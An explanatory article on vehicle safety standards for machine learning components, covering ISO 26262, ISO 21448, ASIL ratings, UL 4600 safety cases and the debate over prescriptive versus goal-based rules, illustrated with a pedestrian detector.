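# Standards for machine learning components in safety-critical vehicles

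## How vehicle safety standards work

Vehicle safety standards set out how carmakers and their suppliers should find dangers in a vehicle's systems, reduce them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the two main standards for electronics and software, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are inadequate even when nothing in them malfunctions. Both also apply to vehicles with machine learning components, which are pieces of software, such as a pedestrian detector, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers disagree about how well these standards work for such components and whether more specific ones would work better.

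### Standards, specifications and regulations

ISO publishes several kinds of document, which differ in how settled their contents are. An International Standard is the finished product. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing or on which full agreement is not yet possible. ISO issues a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) to meet an urgent market need, and within six years must turn it into a standard or withdraw it. ISO 21448 came out as a PAS in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is a more recent PAS. ISO 26262 dates from 2011, with a second edition in 2018. A third edition is in draft, and on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the part about supporting processes.

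None of these documents is law. In the United States, the binding rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are regulations despite their name. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes them as specific tests for specific features, mostly of conventional vehicles rather than automated functions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them and can also act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even in a vehicle that passed every test. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Europe and Japan, among others, use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model and its paperwork before the manufacturer may sell it.

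A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid. A carmaker that buys a camera or a brake controller will often write ISO 26262 into the purchase contract, and a supplier that skips a step is then in breach. After a crash, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and a published standard is a convenient measure of what careful engineers do. Conformity helps the defence but doesn't guarantee its success. In type approval, regulators can cite a standard in the regulation itself or accept conformity as one way of meeting a broader legal duty. ISO (2021) reminds reviewers on the cover of its draft of ISO 21448 that national regulations may come to refer to the finished text.

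### From hazard to ASIL

A car might, for example, use a trained model to look for pedestrians in each camera image and brake by itself when the model detects one in the car's path. SMIRK, an open-source research prototype, does this, and its developers have published their safety analysis, which can guide the example.

ISO 26262 is a standard for functional safety, meaning freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Applying it begins with a hazard analysis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) identifies two hazards: the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake when nobody is there, which the developers call ghost braking. Under ISO 26262, the analyst asks how a malfunction could cause either one. For example, a frozen camera image could hide a pedestrian who has just stepped out, or a corrupted memory cell could change "no pedestrian"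 to "pedestrian" on an empty motorway.

The analyst then rates each hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales, which *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) describes in plain terms. Severity is the harm that could result, from light injuries (S1) to probable death (S3). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, from very rarely (E1) to most of the time (E4). Controllability is how well the driver or someone else can avoid the harm, from easily (C1) to barely or not at all (C3).

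The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how strict the development must be. ISO lists the combinations in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management, and an event rated zero on any scale (no injury, for instance) is not assigned an ASIL.

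The SMIRK developers judge that ghost braking at speed with another car close behind can be fatal and that the driver has no chance to counteract it, so S3 and C3 are reasonable. If following traffic is an everyday situation, exposure is E4 and the total is 10, which means ASIL D. A missed pedestrian is at least as deadly, so it is also S3. But people step in front of cars less often than cars follow one another (say E3), and an attentive driver can still brake (say C2). That makes 8, or ASIL B. These exposure and controllability figures are only illustrative, but they put the hazards in the same order as SMIRK's developers did in a hazard workshop. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) concludes that ghost braking is the main hazard, because a human can make up for a missed pedestrian. The developers' later safety case puts the severity of a missed pedestrian higher and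 sets requirements against both hazards.

The result of this calculation therefore depends heavily on the driver. In the bus study, Becker and his co-authors found that severity and exposure for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users were typically higher with buses than with cars, but that the skill of trained bus drivers offset the difference. They warn that this offset may disappear at high levels of automation. In NHTSA's 2018 study of automated lane centering, a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D with an engaged driver, but all were ASIL D where the driver might not be engaged. A pedestrian detector could therefore receive a higher ASIL without any change to its code if its maker moved it from a driver-assistance product to an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without a supervising driver.

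People can also simply disagree about how to classify a hazard. The bus study gives the example of a railway crossing, which is rare for vehicles in general but a daily event for a bus whose route runs over it. The study found no guidance in ISO 26262 on which exposure to use. SAE, the engineering society, tries to reduce such differences in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), which gives a method and example results. It covers only collision hazards from the motion control systems of passenger cars.

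### What an ASIL obliges a developer to do

For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", and give it the hazard's ASIL. They break the goal down into requirements for the system, then for its hardware and software, which normally inherit its ASIL. They can lower the ASIL of individual parts by using redundancy, provided the redundant parts are sufficiently independent.

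For software, ISO 26262 follows the V-model. On the way down the V, developers write requirements, then an architecture, then the design of each small unit of code. On the way up, they test the units, then the units together, then the whole against the requirements. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) notes that unit testing takes more work at higher integrity levels. Suppose one line of code orders braking if a pedestrian is present, the distance is short and the driver is not already braking. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, so a single test that makes the car brake is enough. Branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways, so a second test must leave the brakes off. Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest measure, requires them to show that each of the three conditions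 can change the outcome on its own, which takes four tests here and more as conditions are added.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 addresses departures from the design. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed (ISO, 2018), and the draft third edition keeps the exclusion. Koopman and Widen point out that this exclusion depends on the assumption that a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

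A learned detector can violate that assumption by failing without a fault. Suppose a man in a dark coat crosses the road at dusk with the sun low behind him. The model does not detect him because its training did not prepare it for this image, and the car hits him. The camera was clean and the processor ran every instruction correctly, so an engineer looking for a fault would not find one.

ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function that is inadequate although nothing is broken. ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. The specification may be incomplete, for example if nobody wrote down that the detector must recognise people in wheelchairs, or the technology may not perform well enough, as with the man at dusk. The circumstance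 that exposes the weakness is called a triggering condition. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. ISO acknowledges that one could regard these weaknesses as a kind of systematic fault, but holds that they need different countermeasures. It explicitly includes insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the scope of ISO 21448.

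Whether a function is adequate depends on where it has to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designs the system. The ODD of SMIRK's first version covered only a straight road, perfect conditions and a single pedestrian. A narrow ODD makes safety easier to show, but then something has to keep the car inside it. Koopman and Widen point out that engineers have often left this to a human operator, and that without one the job falls by default to the automated system.

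Within these limits, developers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are known and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The table applies this sorting to the pedestrian detector.

| Area | Known to the developer? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Safe | An adult crosses a straight road at noon |
| 2 | Yes | Hazardous | Low sun hides a pedestrian, as testers have already seen |
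| 3 | No | Hazardous | A pedestrian carries a large mirror, and nobody has thought of it |
| 4 | No | Safe | A pedestrian walks on stilts; the detector would cope, but nobody has tried |

The aim is to move scenarios out of Areas 2 and 3. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, describe how. Road tests, simulation and structured brainstorming reveal unknown hazards, which moves them from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers then improve the system or restrict its use, and the scenario moves to Area 1 once they have shown that the remedy works. They can also take a strange situation that occurred once in a road test and simulate hundreds of variations of it. Area 4 gets no attention. The industry experts interviewed for the paper agreed that nobody is likely to empty Area 3 completely.

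ISO calls the level of risk that counts as reasonable an acceptance criterion, for example one accident per so many kilometres. A validation target is the test result that would support a claim to have met that criterion. The two figures can differ considerably. Suppose the criterion is at most one ghost braking per million kilometres, and that such events occur independently at a constant rate. A system exactly at the limit would still have a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of driving a million kilometres without one. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the test fleet must cover three million kilometres without an event, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. ISO's definitions use placeholders, X kilometres and Y hours, which the manufacturer has to replace with figures it can defend.

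### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. ISO 26262 calls for a safety case limited to functional safety, while the one in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the safety of the whole system.

For the detector, a claim might be that on straight roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car will stop before it hits an adult standing in its path. The argument connects this claim to measurable quantities. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in the half second that detection and brake build-up might take, and another 12 metres while braking hard on a dry road. The car therefore stops in time if the detector reports the person from 20 metres or more. The evidence would include brake measurements from a test track, the detector's success rate at 20 metres and beyond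 on images not used in its training, and a record of where and when those images were taken.

Most of the difficulty is in the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of the test images. The camera takes many pictures each second, but successive pictures of the same man in the same dark coat are nearly identical, so a model that misses him once will probably miss him again. A team would therefore be wrong to calculate the probability of five misses in a row as 0.02 to the fifth power, about three in a billion, and conclude that the risk is negligible, even though the 2 per cent figure is sound.

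SMIRK's top requirement is that the car shall begin emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The safety case therefore has to cover both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, which is braking when no such collision is imminent. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking. How many errors of each kind are acceptable depends on what "safe" means, and Koopman and Widen observe that under UL 4600 the writer of the safety case has to define it.

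### Methods, records and pass marks

UL 4600 is close to a goal-based standard, which states what a developer must show and lets the developer choose how to show it. A prescriptive standard names the methods, measurements or limits that the developer must use. Few documents are purely one or the other. The NHTSA lane-centering study describes the ISO 26262 process as a flexible framework in which manufacturers may take different approaches to reach an ASIL, but the standard also has detailed tables of software methods for each level.

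A standard can prescribe a method, a record or a pass mark. A method might require testing a pedestrian detector on images from dusk, rain and low sun. A record might document where the training images came from, who labelled them and which groups of pedestrians they contain. A pass mark might require the detector to miss no more than a stated share of pedestrians at 20 metres. ISO 26262 prescribes many methods and records. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to set an acceptance criterion but does not specify its value. The 2021 draft included a worked example of an acceptable false-activation rate for emergency braking, but only in an annex meant as guidance. The American federal standards are built around tests, so they are the natural place to look for pass marks.

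A call for "more specific standards" can mean any of these, and they guard against different failures. A developer can follow the prescribed test method and still build a poor detector, because a method alone does not set how good the result must be. Complete records let an outsider see that the detector is poor, but do not keep it off the road. A pass mark could keep it off the road if the test reflects real street conditions. A detector that finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set without children may still miss children on the street.

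## The case for specific standards and the case for flexible ones

A general safety framework requires adequate evidence but largely leaves the developer to argue what counts as adequate. This works where engineers already agree on what is adequate. A brake engineer and an assessor, for example, will have similar ideas of how many hard stops a new brake disc should survive. Engineers and assessors have no such shared expectations for a trained pedestrian detector, a mathematical proof about software, a hazard analysis drafted by a computer or data from customers' cars. Two developers could therefore conform to the same standard with evidence of very different strength, and an assessor who found one of them unconvincing would have little in the standard to support an objection. More specific standards would define adequate evidence for each of these four cases.

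Some people who accept this argument's diagnosis reject its remedy. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) finds that the hazard-tracing methods of ISO 26262 do not work well for neural networks, but calls for a new, flexible and holistic approach. Koopman and Widen object that industry safety standards still contain assumptions from human-supervised driving. Koopman was also the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, which deliberately leaves methods and limits open. That makes UL 4600 a good test of the argument.

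### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020 to cover vehicles that drive without human supervision. The idea came out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Koopman said at the launch that UL 4600 standardises the safety case, not the product.

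Each clause of the standard states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements". These are things a design team might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The standard grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case Research, which developed the standard with Underwriters Laboratories, call the prompts "seeded hazard lists".

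A vehicle does not have to cope with everything on the lists, but its developer has to argue that the risk from whatever it can't handle is acceptable. UL (2023) gives the example, in the scope of the third edition, of a company that excludes snow from the operational design domain. The safety case must still cover snow, because some will fall without a forecast while vehicles are on the road. The company might argue that a vehicle can stop in its lane when this happens, and give evidence that it happens too rarely for such stops to add much risk.

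Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* is much less demanding about how the work gets done. The first edition (2020) requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of finding the hazards, and it does not require the V-model. UL states that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk. The third edition describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

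### How far two conforming cases can differ

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined sections 8.3 to 8.5 of *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2019), which deal with sensing, perception and machine learning. Under this draft, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the false negative rate (objects the system missed) and the false positive rate (objects it reported that were not there). Other metrics are optional, and the draft does not prescribe how to run the tests. The draft is nearly identical to the first edition, but the second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2022), revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, so the current wording may differ.

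Suppose two companies must each report their detector's false negative rate. Company A tests its detector on 100 encounters with pedestrians and misses none. Company B tests 10,000 encounters and misses 50. A's detector appears better, with a false negative rate of 0 per cent against B's 0.5 per cent. But if the encounters are independent, a detector that misses 3 per cent of pedestrians still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing A's test without a miss (0.97 to the power of 100). At the same level of confidence, B's test rules out any rate above about 0.63 per cent. B has much stronger evidence for a low rate, yet both companies have supplied the required figure.

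The detector's miss rate also depends on whether the company counts images or pedestrians. Suppose each pedestrian appears in 30 successive images, and the detector always misses the person in the first 10 and finds them in the other 20. It then has a miss rate of one third by image and zero by pedestrian, although it may have found some pedestrians too late for the vehicle to stop. If people label the test images by eye, they may also overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat whom the detector overlooks, and that miss won't be counted.

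Hoss and his co-authors similarly divide the problem into test criteria, test scenarios and reference data (the record of what was really on the road). They found no common method for testing perception in the real world. Their literature search ended in 2020, so this finding describes the state of practice when UL 4600 first appeared.

The test environment can matter just as much. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes TIGARS, a British and Japanese project that tested a golf cart whose speed control relied partly on a trained object detector. The team ran the cart's software in a fully virtual simulator. They also put the real cart on rollers in a test room, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. There, the detector often classified the panel as a bed. After any brake command, even a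 spurious one, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The laser scanner sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

None of these problems had appeared in the simulator, so a safety case based only on the simulator results would have looked stronger for the same cart. Some of the difference came from the test room. The team attributed the "bed" to the white space around the printed car, which a real road would not have. The halting was a real weakness, and they proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive commands. The simulator also ran slightly slowly, covering only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing varied so much between runs that the tests were not repeatable.

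The problem is similar for the other kinds of evidence. UL 4600 covers tool qualification, imprecise simulation models and biased field data, so a developer has to address them. But one company may prove that its detector tolerates slight changes in brightness while another proves that its detector tolerates a wide range of weather, and both can list "formal verification" in the safety case. Similarly, a fleet can record a million kilometres on motorways, where pedestrians are rare, and the total will seem like strong evidence of pedestrian safety unless someone checks where the cars drove.

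### What an assessor can object to

UL 4600 requires two reviews. Experts on the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and its claims can be traced to evidence. Koopman explains this division in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in September 2021. The independent assessor may be a company employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. An early proposal for the standard treated external assessment as necessary, for transparency and to capture lessons learned.

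This assessor has firm grounds to object to an omission, because the case does not conform if the false negative rate is missing or if the developer has excluded snow without arguing why that is safe. The argument for specific standards is therefore too strong if it implies that an assessor of a goal-based case has to accept whatever the developer submits. It is more convincing about weak evidence. UL 4600 defines a safety case as "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so an assessor could say that 100 encounters are not compelling. Company A could reply that the standard doesn't specify a number, and the dispute would then be between two professional opinions, possibly those of colleagues.

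Outsiders can't easily settle the question either. The developer does not have to publish the safety case or show it to any third party. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but leaves out the contents of the case, and there is no special certificate for a buyer to look for.

A pass mark would give the assessor something to cite, but a reporting rule would also help. If every false negative rate had to be reported with the number of independent encounters, the definition of a miss and a confidence interval, the assessor could see how weak A's evidence is. The standard would not need to set an acceptable rate.

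### The case against prescription

In 2022 the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, the University of York, the transport research organisation TRL and the self-driving company Five advised the UK Department for Transport on how to approve low-speed automated vehicles. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) recommends that the manufacturer submit a safety case report, which leaves it free to use alternative methods but gives the regulator a record to scrutinise. HORIBA MIRA does not recommend a prescriptive approach because the technology is changing fast and there is no standardised method for assuring its safety.

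The case for specific standards also starts from the lack of a standard method. Both sides agree that practice is unsettled, but they disagree about what a standards committee should do in the meantime. If the committee prescribes a method now, every developer may have to follow one that turns out to be poor, but if it waits, weak evidence will be accepted. Which mistake is worse depends on how many vehicles are already on the road and whether the committee can correct a bad rule quickly.

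Specific standards for machine learning risk locking in outdated methods. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) reports that developers have used several quite different kinds of neural network, lately including large language models, to predict the movements of other road users, and that some now train a single network for the whole driving task. A standard that prescribed tests for the internal structure of one kind of network would soon have applied to few products. The survey also notes that adapting a trained network to a new task changes its internal weights, which invalidates any earlier proof or validation.

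In his guide, Koopman answers the objection that any standard for autonomous vehicles comes too early and will lock in old technology. He says that UL 4600 requires no particular technology or design, and that "continuous maintenance" lets the committee revise it whenever necessary instead of waiting five years or more. He expected a new version every year or two. The second edition appeared in March 2022 and the third in March 2023, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

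The three-year gap could mean that a goal-based text needs little correction, or that a committee finds it hard to keep to a fast schedule. The second reading is a problem for supporters of detailed rules, since a badly chosen test or limit might have stayed in force for the same three years. Koopman also mentions that overly frequent revisions force developers to keep reworking their safety cases, so the standard lets them continue using an older version for a transition period.

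Critics of prescription also fear box-ticking. At the launch, Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, described the appeal of being able to say "I got some stamp". He had earlier worked on the five-star crash ratings at NHTSA. A company that has passed a fixed list of tests may stop looking for dangers the list leaves out. If something then goes wrong, the company can say it met the standard, which shifts part of the responsibility to the committee. A safety case makes this harder because the developer has to state and defend the claim. But UL 4600 contains nearly 300 pages of clauses and prompts, and a team could tick those off too. Koopman answers that developers only have to address the prompts that matter for their vehicle, but this again leaves developers to judge which ones those are.

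Local conditions also make a universal test difficult. HORIBA MIRA argues that a regulator should not approve a vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes if the company has tested it only in Greenwich and Coventry, because roads vary too much. For the same reason, the advice does not set one numerical risk threshold for all vehicles. A manufacturer may compare its system with an average driver, for example, or with a "competent and careful" one. These standards differ because the accident statistics behind the average include drunk and exhausted drivers. Here again, two manufacturers could satisfy the framework while aiming for different levels of safety.

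The same advice is quite specific about trained components. The developer should set numerical requirements for how reliably the system classifies objects, how accurately it estimates their position and speed, and how well it performs when its surroundings change, and should show by testing that it meets them. An audit should check whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the test data should get similar scrutiny. Testers should record a pedestrian whom the system failed to detect even if that person never stepped into the vehicle's path, because recording only collisions would discard most of the information from a test. HORIBA MIRA rejects prescriptive standards for the vehicle as a whole, but for machine learning it recommends particular records and kinds of measurement without specifying the values, which is close to what a moderate supporter of specific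 standards would want.

### What to specify first

UL 4600's designers always expected more specific standards to follow. UL foresees "end-product standards" that would tailor UL 4600 to particular applications, and Fratrik and Nneji listed two due to start in autumn 2020: UL 4600-2 for heavy trucks and UL 4601 for drones. ULSE, as the standards body is now called, reports that it revised UL 4600 itself in 2023 to support autonomous trucks. These plans divide the work by type of vehicle. A truck standard would help with trailers and long braking distances, but it would not by itself establish how many encounters are needed to make a false negative rate credible.

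The TIGARS project's note on standards recommends giving priority to standards for the especially hard problems specific to machine learning, including testing, human factors, systems that adapt and the treatment of training data. It gives lower priority to standards that merely specialise a general one in an obvious way and leave the hard problem unsolved. It also recommends an introductory guide to the whole field, because many IT companies were entering the market without the experience of traditional manufacturers.

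The note also warns about duplication. At the time, three separate ISO groups had published or were planning standards on risk management: one for risk in general, one for software and systems engineering, and one for artificial intelligence. When several committees cover the same topic, their standards can contradict each other, and a developer could then choose the most convenient one. This danger has probably grown since. In 2024, Ullrich and his co-authors counted 102 standards under development that were relevant to the safety of AI in automated driving, about a quarter of them from a single subcommittee on artificial intelligence.

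The survey's main criticism is that automotive standards lag behind general AI standards in their attention to data and to the whole life of a system, from development through use and retraining. General standards existed for data quality in machine learning (the ISO/IEC 5259 series, some parts of which were unfinished) and for the life cycle of AI systems (ISO/IEC 5338), while automotive standards dealt with data mostly in connection with test scenarios. The survey therefore recommends that automotive engineers also consult the general AI standards, and predicts that car-specific ones will eventually follow. It acknowledges that application-specific standards sometimes add nothing, but argues that they are useful for cars, because a car has to satisfy many hardware and electronics standards at once and somebody has to reconcile them.

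This assessment is limited because most of the drafts were not public, so the authors had to judge them from titles and related papers. The automotive AI document, ISO/PAS 8800, was still unfinished. They also see a place for flexible standards, favouring goal-based safety cases like those of UL 4600 and methods that do not depend on the design of the network. They propose making data central to the safety argument, for instance by monitoring whether the images a car captures on the road still resemble those in its training set.

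Rules about data should also age more slowly than rules about network design, since every trained model has training data, whatever its structure. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that standards must require a specification of the training set and measures of how well the set covers it. The paper also warns that at high integrity levels, better training data alone are unlikely to reduce the error rate enough, because the number of possible situations grows so quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and clothing, with five values each, give 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million.

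### Supplements for particular techniques

The aviation industry addresses specific software techniques in supplements, so it does not have to rewrite its general standard for each one. That standard, DO-178C, lists objectives that developers of aircraft software must meet, and more objectives apply when a failure could cause greater harm. The supplements cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (DO-333), and a companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification. Each supplement states which general objectives still apply to its technique, which change and which new ones it adds. Developers who do not use the technique can ignore the supplement.

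DO-332, the supplement on object-oriented programming, shows how a standard can define adequate evidence. In such programs, one line of code may request a reading from "a sensor" without specifying which type of sensor will respond. Testing one type reveals little about the others. DO-332 lets the developer address this by proving that every type behaves according to the general description of a sensor, running the general tests on every type, or testing every type everywhere the program makes the request. The developer can choose among these methods, but an assessor who finds that only one type was tested can cite DO-332 as grounds for objecting.

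A supplement for trained perception could do the same for cars. It could define what counts as a missed pedestrian, require each error rate to be reported with the number of independent encounters behind it, and list acceptable ways of showing that the test images represent the operational design domain. UL 4600 or ISO 26262 would remain the general standard, and a committee could revise the supplement without reopening it. This would address much of the worry about outdated methods, provided the committee made the revisions.

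The comparison with aviation is imperfect in two ways. The aviation supplement could draw on decades of experience with object-oriented languages, whereas experience with machine learning is still accumulating. Aviation authorities also examine software evidence before they certify an aircraft, while carmakers in some countries, including the United States, certify their own vehicles. There, a precise objective is of limited use unless somebody outside the company checks whether the developer has met it.

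CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards body, takes a lighter approach. It adds material on artificial intelligence and machine learning to the general standard for railway software, mainly as clarifications and supplementary guidance. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. Committees can usually agree on guidance sooner than on requirements, but an assessor cannot fail a developer for departing from guidance.

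## Where ISO 26262's software rules do not fit trained models

The need for a supplement covering trained perception in cars depends on how much of ISO 26262 still works for it. The standard's software rules fit a trained pedestrian detector badly. These rules, set out in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (ISO, 2018), follow the V-model and assume that someone can write down what a unit must do, a programmer turns this text into code, and a colleague can read the code and compare it with the text.

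In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined every requirement in the 2011 edition of Part 6 and asked what it could mean for a component trained on labelled examples. That edition lists 83 methods, from naming conventions to tests of the complete software, and the ASIL determines how strongly it recommends each one. The researchers kept the requirements that still worked, rewrote others and proposed new ones where they found gaps.

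### Specification

Part 6 requires a description of each software unit detailed enough for someone to implement it. Salay and Czarnecki use two requirements to show why this is difficult. An engineer can define precisely what it means to detect every obstacle within 10 metres, and program this with lidar or radar. Detecting every pedestrian within 10 metres requires a definition of a pedestrian, and any list of features leaves somebody out, such as a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden behind a van. The training images can't serve as the definition either, because they are a finite collection and a specification has to cover every image the camera might take.

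The rule therefore has to be adapted before it applies. Salay and Czarnecki would require the strongest partial specification the developer can write, along with requirements for the data. The images would have to cover the range of situations the car will meet, with more examples of the dangerous ones. Salay and Czarnecki would also require a check, before any training starts, of whether the developer can specify the function completely. If so, the developer would have to program it rather than train a model. A car that only needs to avoid hitting things might use a programmed obstacle detector, though it might also brake for an empty cardboard box.

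A partial specification is a statement that must hold for all inputs but does not settle every case. One of their examples is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers and Rodrigo Queiroz, put the limit at 9 feet. Being under 8 feet is a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so software can use it to reject a giant figure on a billboard and prevent ghost braking. The limit does not help the detector find a man in a dark coat. It can also cause harm, because a filter based on it would discard a correct detection of a performer on metre-high stilts.

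Finding the man in the dark coat requires a sufficient condition, such as "anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is a pedestrian". But a program that checks this condition must first find legs and arms among the pixels, and nobody can completely define those either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to the image, although the models that do this also learn partly from examples.

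Other partial specifications describe changes to the input that should not affect the output. If F is the detector, I an image and g an operation that adds snow to it, then F(g(I)) must equal F(I). Testers can generate thousands of snowy images this way without labelling any of them. However, a detector that misses the same person with and without snow also meets this requirement, so the test can miss consistent errors.

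### Design rules and code review

The 2011 edition lists ten design principles for code. For example, programmers should initialise every variable, avoid using one name for two things and avoid recursion, in which a function calls itself. These principles prevent mistakes and make a program easier to follow. A neural network's behaviour, however, comes from its weights, which are numbers set by training and contain no variable names or function calls. The principles still apply to the program that loads the weights and runs the network, but they serve no purpose for the weights, since a team could follow all ten even if the network had learned nothing.

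*An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends that the standard state the intent of such rules instead of their details. For instance, the standard could require developers to use accepted ways of making an implementation clearer, but let them choose the technique. Salay and Czarnecki turn this into a rule that developers of trained models should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case.

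Code review has the same problem. In a walk-through or inspection, colleagues read the code and look for errors. A modern network may contain hundreds of millions of weights. Reading 100 million at one per second would take more than three years, and the reader would still not know how the network handles low sun. Reviewing the weights is therefore of no practical use unless someone can translate them into a form that people understand. Salay and Czarnecki point out that such a translation would be valuable even without a full specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians and could notice bad logic.

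Some tools partly explain a network's decision, for example with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced it. If the map for a correctly detected pedestrian highlights the stripes of the crossing, the network may have learned that people stand near stripes, and it could miss someone who crosses elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki would require an analysis of why each test passed or failed, to catch correct detections made for the wrong reason. They accept only explanations that reflect the model's actual computation. Some systems instead learn to produce the reasons a person would give, which can sound convincing but have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

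### Structural coverage

The standard's coverage measures show how much of the code the tests have run. For a neural network, tests with a handful of images can reach full coverage.

Two test images can be enough to cover all of a neural network's code, because the network repeats one small calculation. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In a common design, it then outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero if it is not. The code for this is a few lines inside a loop, which the computer runs millions of times for a single image. Some sums are positive and others are negative, so one image executes every line in the loop and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, this also satisfies modified condition/decision coverage. After the loop, one line compares the network's score with a threshold and reports a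 pedestrian or no pedestrian. Testing that line both ways takes a second image.

Two images can therefore achieve full coverage of a simple detector by the strictest measure in Part 6. A real detector needs a few more images because it has more code, for example to merge overlapping detections. In a hand-written program, an untested branch may contain a rule that nobody has checked. A network's code contains no rules about pedestrians, so covering all of it provides almost no evidence about whether the car will recognise one.

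Researchers have proposed replacements, which Salay and Czarnecki think could serve the original intent. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. It does depend on the weights, but it counts each neuron separately, and a neuron's response also depends on the other neurons. Even 300 neurons that can each be on or off have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A test set could activate every neuron and still contain no picture of a pedestrian against low sun.

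### Unit testing

The testing rules fit trained models better, because many test methods check only the software's inputs and outputs. Testers can still divide possible images into classes, such as day and night, and choose cases near the boundaries. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the five unit-testing methods in Part 6, with mixed results.

| Method | With a trained detector | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
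| Requirements-based test | Testers check the detector against the partial specification | Only as far as that specification reaches |
| Interface test | Testers check that images and results pass correctly between components | Yes |
| Fault injection test | Testers alter weights at random and observe the effect | After adaptation |
| Resource usage test | Testers measure memory and computing time | Yes |
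| Back-to-back test of model against code | The original comparison is between a design model and the code written from it | No |

The larger difficulty is deciding what to do when a trained model fails a test. Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software has its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure is serious at every ASIL, since programmers can always correct an error on a known input. But if a trained detector misses 2 per cent of 10,000 test images, the team has 200 failures to assess, and retraining to correct some of them may cause others. A detector's errors also differ from the random hardware failures that ISO 26262 tolerates at a low rate. A worn component fails at unpredictable moments, whereas the detector may fail every time a certain kind of person appears.

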